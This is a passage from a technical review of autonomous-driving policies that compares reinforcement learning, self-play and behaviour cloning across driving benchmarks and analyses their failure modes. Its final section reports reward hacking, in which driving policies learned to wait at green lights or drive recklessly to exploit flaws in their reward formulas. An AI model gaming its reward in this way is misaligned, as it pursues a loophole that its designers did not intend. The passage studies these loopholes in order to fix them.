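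The amount of training mattered a great deal. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the left lane sometimes managed to merge. After about 90 million km, every car did so reliably. Stopping the experiment early would have suggested that self-play cannot teach merging, and any comparison that gives reinforcement learning little training could mislead in the same way.

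The finished policy went to three public benchmarks without further training and beat the best specialist on each:

- On CARLA's Longest6 routes it scored 92 out of 100, against 83 for a hand-written expert.
- On nuPlan with reactive traffic it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner.
- In Waymax it collided in 0.43% of scenes, against 4.59% for the best clone that Waymax's developers had trained.

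Only the Waymax result directly compares self-play with a cloned policy, and the two policies had very different amounts of experience. The clone learned from recordings of a few seconds each, while Gigaflow's policy had driven 1.6 billion km. Gigaflow's policy also drove less like the people in the recordings. On average it was 5.87 metres from the human's position, compared with 2.26 metres for the clone, and it drove about 7% farther than the humans.

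Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on two of the benchmarks. They attributed all 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise, replayed pedestrians or other vehicles running red lights. Of the 187 in Waymax, they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the policy developers' own judgments, although they released videos of all the cases. If they are right, the benchmarks can no longer separate good policies from very good ones, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the simulator. Recorded human driving supports this view. When Waymax's developers replayed recorded human paths among simulated drivers, the replayed cars collided in 0.61% of scenes, more often than Gigaflow's policy did.

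### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that their policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For this test they put 50 copies of the policy in each simulated world and gave every copy cautious reward weights. They switched off the random disturbances to vehicle motion, made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, and had the policy choose an action 15 times a second instead of about three.

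Beside this figure they cite two for human drivers: about 829,000 km per police-reported crash across the United States, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The human figures differ from each other by a factor of 33, because they cover different roads and count different events. The simulated figure differs from both in more basic ways:

- Every other driver was the same network with the same cautious settings. The test contained no people, and two copies that share a convention about who goes first will seldom clash over it.
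- The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. It had no cameras to misread a scene, and there was no rain or ice.
- The roads came from the simulator in which the policy had trained.
- A simulated incident includes the lightest touch, while people do not report many minor scrapes to the police.

The last difference biases the comparison in favor of the human drivers, and the others bias it in favor of the policy. The published numbers are not enough to work out the net effect.

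The test gives some evidence about long drives, because each episode lasted ten minutes, or about 9,000 decisions, and the policy's errors did not build up into crashes. It is unknown whether a cloned policy would do as well, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test one under the same conditions.

### Scores against cloned and rule-based planners

Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs every planner in the same setting, as Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues did in *CaRL* (2025). Their reinforcement learning policy, also called CaRL, earns reward almost entirely for completing its route. They tested it in CARLA on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged emergencies. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, each route takes roughly four to seven minutes, far longer than the scenes in most other comparisons.

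The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73, CaRL scored 64, and PlanT, which learned by imitating PDM-Lite, scored 62. PlanT finished more of its routes than CaRL (96% against 82%), but CaRL had lower rates of collision with vehicles (0.36 against 0.43) and pedestrians (0.01 against 0.07). CaRL's score varied by about two points between training runs, which is about as much as its lead over PlanT.

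This is weak evidence that cloning must collapse on long drives. The clone scored 11 points lower than its teacher, but over several minutes it did about as well as the reinforcement learning policy. Its teacher, PDM-Lite, was also unusually easy to imitate because it is a fixed program that behaves more consistently than a group of human drivers. However, PDM-Lite receives the type and parameters of each upcoming emergency from the simulator, an advantage the clone could not copy.

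The reinforcement learning planners differed from one another far more than CaRL differed from the clone. Two earlier ones, Roach and Think2Drive, scored 22 and 7 on the same routes. An early version of CaRL scored 31 with 10 million training samples, and increasing that to 300 million raised the score to 64. These scores are not comparable with Gigaflow's 92, because Jaeger and colleagues converted the routes to a newer, harder version of the benchmark in which the traffic drives two to three times faster.

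They also trained CaRL in nuPlan and ran it and other planners on the same 1,118 scenes, each 15 seconds long. The table also includes the score that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported for Gigaflow's policy on this set.

| Planner | How it was made | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Human driving | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
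| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow's policy | Self-play | not reported | 93.8 |

The two pure imitation planners lose about seven and eight points when the traffic reacts, while CaRL loses less than one. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the imitation planners learned from recordings and reactive traffic moves differently. But the human path also drops by 13 points, because it repeats what the driver did in real traffic, and simulated cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) end up in different places. A high score in this column therefore shows that a planner can handle IDM cars, but doesn't prove that it drives better than a person. PDM-Closed, which loses almost nothing, is an extension of IDM.

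### Changing the objective and keeping the recordings

In all these experiments, only the reinforcement learning policies could practise in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning removes that difference by learning from the same fixed recordings as the clones. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained clones and an offline policy on about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The best clone and the offline policy had the same network architecture.

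The offline method, conservative Q-learning, trains a value network on the recordings with an extra penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions in general and raises it for the actions that the recorded drivers took. The policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated value, so it stays close to what the recorded drivers did but can favour the better of their actions. The reward favoured progress along the route and penalized discomfort and any projected time to collision below 2.5 seconds.

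In tests on 1,000 unseen Waymax scenes, the best clone succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%, while the offline reinforcement learning policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. The clone had a low prediction error in training, but in closed loop it drifted off a straight road in one scene and drove in circles in another. Two simpler clones collided more often, in 39.2% and 45.8% of scenes.

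The clone is a poor representative of imitation learning, though. Guillen-Perez reports that it overfitted, meaning that its error was much higher on new data than on the training data. It was also trained to output a single action under a squared-error loss, which tends to average incompatible choices. The best clone from Waymax's developers, which chose among discrete actions, collided in 4.59% of scenes. The two tests differ in their details, but the gap between 31% and under 5% suggests that better cloning could have achieved much of the improvement that Guillen-Perez credits to reinforcement learning. Both of his policies also received ten points from the path that the human went on to drive, which a car on the road would not have. The scenes that the paper calls "long-horizon" last nine seconds.

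In *ZTRS*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference with policies that take camera images as input. ZTRS chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 paths, each four seconds long. For every recorded scene, software scores all the paths for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and training shifts probability towards the paths with high scores. The network never controls a car during training, so ZTRS has a reinforcement learning objective but is not trained in closed loop.

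On the Navtest benchmark, the planner proposes one path per scene and a simulator scores it. The network scored 86.2 when it learned from human paths and 85.3 when it learned from rewards alone. When Li and colleagues removed a penalty for switching abruptly between plans, the reward-only score fell to 84.2 and the planned path changed erratically from one moment to the next. The score fell to 75.0 when the network received rewards for one randomly sampled path per scene instead of all 16,384. Reward-only learning from images thus came close to imitation, but only when the network received rewards for a very large number of paths per scene.

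The claim of zero imitation also needs qualifying, because Li and colleagues built their menu of candidate paths by grouping paths from the nuPlan recordings, so every option resembles something people have done. Some of the imitation planners they compare with, such as Hydra-MDP++, also learn from rule-based scores as well as from human paths. In 345 closed-loop scenes with rendered images, ZTRS scored 28.9 overall against 28.6 for GTRS-Dense, which uses imitation. ZTRS did better in the easy and hard scenes and worse in the medium and extreme ones, so there is little reason to rank one above the other.

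### Closed-loop training from camera images

Closed-loop training from images needs a simulator that can draw what the cameras would see from positions the recording vehicle never occupied. *RAD* uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small coloured blobs that a graphics processor can render quickly from a new viewpoint. The team first trained a policy by imitation on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then reconstructed 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic, using 3,968 for further training and keeping 337 for testing.

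The further training mixed reinforcement learning steps with imitation steps in different proportions, starting from the imitation-trained policy each time:

| Reinforcement to imitation steps | Collision ratio | Average distance from human path (m) | Longitudinal jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 | 3.93 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 | 4.20 |
| 2:1 | 0.137 | 0.274 | 4.54 |
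| 4:1 | 0.089 | 0.257 | 4.50 |
| 8:1 | 0.125 | 0.323 | 5.29 |

Over the 337 test scenes, the ratios correspond to about 77 collisions for imitation only and 30 for the 4:1 mixture, a gap too large to be chance. The 4:1 and 8:1 mixtures differ by about 12 scenes, and the team picked the best mixture on the same scenes it used for the final comparison, so the exact optimum is doubtful. The often-quoted threefold reduction in collisions is relative to VADv2, an earlier imitation planner by several of the same researchers. Compared with the team's own imitation-only version, the reduction is 2.6-fold.

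The imitation steps kept the car closer to the human path, but they do not appear to have made its speed smoother. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was higher in every mixture than with reinforcement learning alone.

"Reinforcement only" is also a loose label here, because two of the four reward terms penalize leaving the human's path or heading. The reward itself therefore partly trains the policy to imitate. The team also added extra training objectives that push the policy toward specific corrections. After a collision with something ahead, for example, one raises the probability of braking, and after a collision on the left another raises the probability of steering right. When the team removed all of these extra objectives, the collision ratio rose to 0.249, slightly worse than imitation alone.

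Reinforcement learning from images can fail outright without such help. *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation* (Álvarez Guinarte, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, started from Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner that others had trained by imitation. In closed loop, the points of its planned path moved closer and closer together. The controller set a lower speed when the points were closer, so the car slowed and eventually stopped in the middle of the road.

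Álvarez Guinarte first tried to correct this on a single reconstructed scene with proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind Gigaflow, CaRL and RAD. Training was unstable with several rewards. Some runs broke down numerically and others produced a car that left the road, so he abandoned the method. He then used closed-loop imitation, in which the planner drives and the loss compares its plan with the recorded path. The planner mastered the same scene in a single run.

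With 250 scenes, the planner's benchmark score rose slightly and its comfort fell. With 641 scenes, and with the heading corrected as well as the position, the score collapsed to about 11, well below that of the starting planner. Álvarez Guinarte suspected that the training target was the cause, because it required a car that had drifted from the recorded path to return almost immediately, which no car can do. A gentler target, which started from the car's current position and gradually merged into the recorded path, prevented the collapse but did not clearly improve on the original planner.

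DAgger avoids this problem because an expert is available to supply the correction. Someone working only from a recording has to invent it. RAD made reinforcement learning from images work with more scenes, a stronger starting policy and its extra objectives, so the thesis, which is a small project, does not show that the approach is hopeless. It does show that a successful result can depend heavily on engineering beyond what the method's name describes.

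### Longer drives and real cars

Most of these scores come from scenes of 8 to 15 seconds, and multiplying them out does not give usable forecasts for longer trips. BC-SAC failed in 2.81% of ordinary ten-second segments, and the plain clone failed in 3.64%. If a ten-minute drive consisted of 60 independent segments, they would fail in 82% and 89% of drives, respectively. But each segment starts with the car exactly where the recorded driver was, which removes any drift from the previous segment and hides compounding error. Log replay also adds collisions that an attentive driver would have prevented. The first distortion makes the estimates too low and the second makes them too high, by unknown amounts.

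The CARLA routes of Jaeger and colleagues avoid the first distortion because the car drives for several minutes without a reset, but they have other limits. CaRL was tested in the same towns where it trained, and it faced only the seven types of emergency it had practised. Its two main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind after another car ran a red light. CARLA's scoring rule counts a rear-end collision as the fault of the car in front, which partly explains the second failure.

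Much of the evidence leaves out perception, because BC-SAC, Gigaflow's policy, CaRL and the policies of Guillen-Perez all receive a clean description of the scene instead of images. Li and colleagues report that on Navhard, a harder benchmark with real and synthetic scenes, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 51.3 with true positions, while the best planner relying on sensors scored 45.5. The scores come from different planners, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much imperfect perception lowers performance.

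None of these experiments put a policy in a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they can make no claim about real-world driving until they have transferred their policy to a physical car, and Jaeger and colleagues leave that step to future work. In 2019, Alex Kendall and colleagues taught a car to keep its lane through reinforcement learning on the road itself. Li and colleagues mention that this attempt ran into safety and efficiency problems, which is why later researchers moved the trial and error into simulators.

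## Failure analysis: shortcuts in policies trained on human driving

A cloned policy can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings and still drive badly because it relies on a shortcut instead of the real reason for the action, a problem also called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can reach a very low error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. If engineers mask the dashboard in the training images, the network has to learn to respond to the road instead, for example by braking for a pedestrian.

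Behaviour cloning estimates $p(a \mid o)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when observation $o$ occurs in the recordings. Controlling a car requires $p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(o))$, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if someone set $o$ by hand. Suppose a driver brakes 2% of the time, and a dashboard light comes on when they brake. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the light is on is close to 1. If a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake only 2% of the time. Recordings alone cannot in general distinguish the two probabilities, because they don't include interventions like this one.

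As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose hiding random subsets of the inputs during training, so that one network contains a policy for every subset. They then find the right subset by letting these policies act and comparing their rewards, or by asking an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. The second option took far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that needs neither expert answers nor rewards, but the experimenter must be able to choose the state in which the system starts. They tested it on two simple control tasks, neither of them driving. Both approaches need some control over the system, which a fixed log of human driving does not offer.

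### Copying the past

On a real road, the car's own recent motion is a misleading cue, like the dashboard light. Suppose again that a driver brakes 2% of the time, in episodes of three seconds, and that the policy makes ten decisions a second. An hour contains 36,000 decisions and 24 braking episodes. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets the brake wrong only when an episode starts or ends, which is 48 times, or 0.13% of decisions. In closed loop, the previous action is the policy's own, so if it sets off without braking, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common special case of causal confusion, in which the previous action is the misleading cue.

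De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks to imitate experts on standard control tasks and Atari games, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. In the games, that action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the predictions but lowered the score.

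The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (0.834 against 0.989 on an error measure). But when driving in the game, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions as the other policy. It also collided about twice as often, though this difference is uncertain because collision counts varied widely between runs.

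Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, trained *ChauffeurNet*, a policy meant for a real car, on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth. They explain that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if its recent motion already shows it slowing down, and will then never stop by itself. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forces the network to use the stop sign.

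Speed alone can cause a similar failure. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a clone in CARLA that received one camera image and the car's current speed. A 30-second wait at a red light gives about 300 frames in which the car stays still and one in which it moves off. The clone learned to stay still when its speed was zero and sometimes never restarted, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

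Among clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the clones trained on 10 hours did best. The demonstrations came from a program that drove in a single town, so the extra hours added many ordinary frames but little variety.

A second output that predicted the car's speed from the image reduced the problem by pushing the network to use visual signs of motion. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart. Chance also affected how the networks failed. Of two that differed only in their random seed, one tended to run into the vehicles ahead and the other kept stopping for no reason.

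### Steering for the route marker

In CARLA, most recent policies receive their route as target points, positions in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared a clone trained with target points to one trained with simple commands such as "turn right at the next junction". On routes of about 1.5 km, the clone with commands completed 56% of the distance and strayed from the route 0.86 times per kilometre. The clone with target points completed 84% and never strayed.

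The reason was that the policies had learned a shortcut, which was to steer towards the next target point. This is nearly always right in the training data because the expert always drives through the target points. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the policy planned a path straight to the nearest point. If the point is close, this brings the car back to the centre of the lane and removes its accumulated drift. If the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner into the opposing lane. These clones therefore appeared to resist compounding error partly because the target points from the map corrected them every 30 metres or so.

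A decoder that preserved the spatial layout of the scene, combined with training on shifted and rotated camera images, cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre. But better scene features did not remove the bias towards the target point. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the target point lay in the next lane, its starting policy steered aggressively towards it and ignored the traffic, and that it did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle.

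The paper attributes the shortcut to two features of the design. A single route point does not tell the policy how to carry out a manoeuvre that crosses several lanes, and the network received the point only after it had finished processing the scene. Supplying three points instead of one, at an earlier stage, raised the score on routes of about two kilometres from 34 to 42 out of 100. The revised policy also left its route more often because it no longer snapped back to the next point after a mistake, which exposed a weakness in recovery that the shortcut had hidden.

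### Averaging at a fork

The averaging that makes a clone creep into a gap in oncoming traffic can also steer it between the two branches of a fork and into the barrier. This happens because the training objective favors a compromise between two correct answers, not because the network has mistaken one cue for another.

Averaging over speed can be harmless or even useful. Slowing down is often a reasonable response to uncertainty, whereas driving between the two branches of a fork never is. The expert that Jaeger and colleagues cloned drove at one of four speeds (29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h), but the clone also used the speeds in between. It slowed down when it was uncertain whether a light would change or a cyclist would cut in. When they made a version of the policy choose the most likely speed, its collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted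 by the network's confidence in each, lowered the rate to 0.83.

### Why open-loop scores miss these faults

A policy that continues its past motion scores well in open-loop tests for most of a drive. Nguyen and colleagues list results for a small network that receives only the car's own state. On a Waymo benchmark that scores planned paths against human ratings, it reached 7.31, compared with 7.51 for their camera-based policy and 8.10 for the human drivers.

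The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research group that includes several of the *LEAD* researchers, gives an example in which a human drove at 100 km/h. A policy that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls behind by 8.33 metres every second. Averaged over eight points half a second apart, its error is 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 metres. A policy that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of only 0.90 metres. The crash therefore has an error about twenty times smaller than the cautious drive.

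NAVSIM, a benchmark that KE:SAI's researchers helped create, simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores safety, progress and comfort. A simplified version gives the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car zero. The policy cannot replan during the simulation, so the test does not show a policy repeating its own mistakes. A later version tests recovery by adding pre-rendered camera views from displaced positions. KE:SAI and its partners now also run a challenge in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which renders new images after every action and feeds them back to the policy.

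Even a closed-loop test can miss the copycat problem if the car's recent motion already points towards the goal, as it usually does in recorded scenes. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a test that breaks this link in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They kept the first second of each of 3,888 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and added new goals that the car could reach by turning, going straight or changing lane, which gave 9,096 test cases. They compared a motion-prediction network trained by imitation with a version that passed its features to a reinforcement learning policy.

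| Policy | Goals | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation | With new goals | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement | With new goals | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The imitation network reached far fewer of the new goals, but the comparison is unfair because only the reinforcement learning policy received the goal as an input. The imitation network proposes six paths. It reached 30.8% of the goals when it followed whichever path ended nearest the goal, and only 20.6% when it followed its most probable path. Part of the drop therefore comes from missing information rather than from copying past motion.

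Reinforcement learning raised completion mostly by getting cars unstuck, and many of those cars then crashed or left the road. Some of the collisions come from the simulated traffic, since replaying the human drivers' paths still led to collisions in 17.6% of the original scenes. The benchmark is good evidence that recorded goals make a cloned policy look better than it is, but weaker evidence that adding a reward fixes the problem.

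### The KE:SAI recipe

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is the best reply so far to the claim that imitation cannot be enough. It was published in November with its code, model weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones. The policy has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera. It trains on about 1,800 hours of public recordings: 1,650 from NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. Training takes less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

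The recipe withholds the inputs that invite shortcuts until the network has learned to manage without them. It has three stages:

- **Pretraining.** The network learns only to perceive. From the camera images it draws a map of the surroundings as seen from above and marks the objects in it.
- **Midtraining.** The team attaches a planner, which receives the car's speed but no target points. At a fork, the planner has to choose a road from the scene alone.
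- **Posttraining.** The planner now receives target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, while the perception network stays fixed.

In the last stage of training, the software drops each target point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the training samples, so the planner still has to drive by what the camera shows. Target points then help it choose a branch at a fork, but it gains little by following them blindly. With the same amount of computation, introducing target points only in this last stage worked better than supplying them from the start.

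To avoid averaging, the planner uses a diffusion model trained by flow matching. The model learns to turn random noise into a plausible path, so different noise samples can lead to different branches of a fork. The policy also receives the camera image from one second earlier. Without it, the car's own speed would be the planner's only clue to how the scene is moving, and a planner that relies on its own speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Information about the past made driving worse in the GTA V experiment, but here that information is an image of the road, which is harder to copy than a list of the car's own past positions.

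KE:SAI tested one set of weights on six benchmarks. On each, its policy performed about as well as the best published policy that also learned only by imitating humans and was not tuned for that benchmark. In AlpaSim it beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1 as a 10-billion-parameter model that also writes out its reasoning, and according to KE:SAI it learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving. KE:SAI's policy has about 1/147 as many parameters and learned from 1/44 as much driving data. This suggests that many failures blamed on imitation come from the choice of inputs and the order of training, and that more data from the same kind of driving is a poor substitute for fixing those choices.

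The six-benchmark comparison leaves out policies with closed-loop fine-tuning, so the recipe does not show that imitation matches methods that use a reward. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on two versions of NAVSIM and on the closed-loop benchmark HUGSIM without using any human paths. A privileged planner learns by reinforcement learning in scenes rebuilt from logs, and a camera-based policy then imitates it. Unlike a recorded human, the planner can drive the same scene towards several different goals. NVIDIA now also offers a tool for reinforcement learning in AlpaSim after initial training on recordings.

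Long drives remain the harder test. Nguyen and colleagues note that simulators built from recordings can run only short drives, and AlpaSim's scenes are built this way. Their own clone, which learned from a program in CARLA, scored 95 out of 100 on routes of about 150 metres, close to its teacher's 97. On routes averaging 12.4 km in a town absent from its training, the clone's distance-adjusted score was 4, compared with 58.5 for a closely related rule-based expert. Training in that town raised the clone's score only to 14.7. These routes are much harder than ordinary driving because each contains about 100 staged hazards, and this clone did not use the three-stage recipe. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and the clone's inability to recover once it leaves the route.

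### What demonstrations leave out

Skilled drivers rarely crash or drift off the road, so their recordings contain few near-crashes and few recoveries. Bansal and colleagues had no real collisions in their 30 million examples, and a policy trained by imitation alone got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. To create the missing situations, they took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The team kept these and added penalties for both. They gave all the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

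With these changes, the policy drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Engineers wrote their own preferences into the penalties, much as they would with a reward, so the policy no longer learned only by imitation. Bansal and colleagues thought merging might still need reinforcement learning, because it depends on how other drivers respond.

It is less clear how much variety a demonstration set needs. Kieto (2026) collected data in three stages for *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. The first was about seven minutes of manual driving, which produced a policy that followed the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. The second was several hours of broader recordings. In the third, a program listed every starting position on two maps, found which turns were possible from each, and kept only recordings in which the car made an allowed turn. This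 produced 448 recordings totalling 3.3 hours.

The final policy drove on its own for hours without a collision, both on its training routes and on new ones. Kieto also saw it drive in a town that was not in the training data, and sometimes return to the road after large deviations. That is encouraging for lane keeping, since the policy makes 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour. But Kieto did not measure these drives systematically, and there was no traffic. Although the recordings were balanced between left turns, right turns and straight driving, 89% of the training samples showed straight driving, because most of each recording passes before or after the junction.

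The policy also received 25 points, two metres apart, along the centre of the lane ahead. These came from the simulator's map, and the camera images showed markers of this route painted on the road. Its recoveries may therefore also come from the target-point shortcut. Kieto proposes comparing training on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 3.3 hours of the same data, which would separate the effect of coverage from the other changes between stages.

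Engineers can hide the speed or the target points because they know these cues mislead. Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their cloned policy reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones. According to a summary on KE:SAI's *Talks* page of a September 2026 lecture by Andreas Geiger, leading cloned policies had memorized how to avoid familiar obstacles and ignored new ones when tested on Fail2Drive, a set of paired CARLA routes with objects and situations they had never encountered. In another lecture, Geiger reported that reinforcement learning in simulated reconstructions of dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45%, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 14 times as much pretraining data.

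A recording also shows what the driver did but not why. If the driver brakes for something that the policy's sensors cannot see, the network has to link the braking to some other cue. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CARLA. Their usual expert was a program that knew about pedestrians behind the car and vehicles hidden from view. They rewrote it to react only to what the policy's sensors could detect and to leave wider margins. The new expert drove no better, but the same network improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on the two-kilometre routes when trained on the same amount of the new expert's driving.

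Human drivers cannot be modified in this way. If a driver waits at a junction for a cyclist seen in the mirror, and the car has only a front camera, then in the recording the car stands still on a road that looks empty.

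## Failure analysis: loopholes in policies trained on rewards

While developing CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on the reward of an earlier planner, Roach, and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward is a sum of terms for speed, position and heading. The speed term compares the car's speed with a target computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through a green light loses only a few seconds of reward before the next red, without risking a collision.

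Some invented numbers show how waiting can win. Suppose that waiting pays 1 per step for 60 of every 70 steps, while driving always pays 1 but carries a 0.3% chance per step of a crash that ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices are worth

$$V_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{60}{70}\cdot\frac{1}{1-0.99} \approx 86 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{drive}} = \frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.997} \approx 77$$

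The value of waiting is an average over the light's cycle. When the light turns green, it is about 81, which is still higher than the value of driving. Driving is better at that moment only if the crash risk is below about 0.24% per step, or one crash every 42 seconds at ten steps a second. A policy early in training crashes more often than that, so waiting has the higher value.

Jaeger and colleagues found that after about 2 million training samples, the policy remained stationary at green lights. Many training runs later no longer did this, but the finished policies still slowed as they approached a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second, then sped up once it had passed the light. It presumably slowed because this improved its chance of catching the next red.

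In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward formula rewards the wrong behaviour, as in the green-light example, and the designer has to change the formula. In the second, the formula is reasonable but the simulator has a bug or lacks a constraint, and the designer has to fix the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. It adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

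Other driving rewards also encourage standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car also receives. BC-SAC's reward had no term for progress, so standing still would be the best choice in traffic that reacts to the car. Jaeger and colleagues argue that BC-SAC learned to drive only because its objective also included imitation and because replayed cars, which don't react, run into a stationary car.

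### Paying only for progress

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a single payment for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} \; - \; T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step t, each $p_{t,i}$ is a soft penalty between 0 and 1, and T is a terminal penalty for certain infractions that end the episode. In CARLA the penalties work as follows:

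| Behaviour | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Collision or running a red light | Episode ends and the policy loses 1 point |
| Leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying over 30 m from the route, standing still for 90 seconds | Episode ends |
| Driving on the pavement or in a lane for oncoming traffic | Progress earns nothing |
| Drifting from the lane centre (outside junctions) | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
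| Speeding | Factor falls to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Predicted collision within one second | Factor of 0.5 for the next 50 seconds |
| Exceeding any of six comfort limits | Factor between 0.5 and 1 for the next 50 seconds |

A car standing at a green light completes none of its route, so $RC_t$ and the reward are both zero. Driving now earns more than standing still, even for the clumsy driver in the example above. At 5 metres per second on a one-kilometre route, the car earns 0.05 points per step, and with a 0.3% crash risk its discounted future reward is about 3.6 points. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car cannot collect reward forever by repeating a behaviour.

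CaRL's new reward also lets the policy choose its own lane. Roach's training ended an episode whenever the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane set by a route-planning program. Its policy therefore had to change lanes at fixed places, and it often crashed into vehicles already in the target lane.

The drawback of a simple reward is that it gives a policy less guidance early in training. With 256 samples per network update, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the policy trained on Roach's reward learned not to drive on many routes, where it still earned high rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a policy abandon such behavior.

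Moving to nuPlan opened a different loophole. Its scenes always last 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early can collect no more reward, so it has no incentive to avoid a crash. The policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus that makes up 60% of the total reward, so a car standing still for the whole scene would collect 60 of the 100 points.

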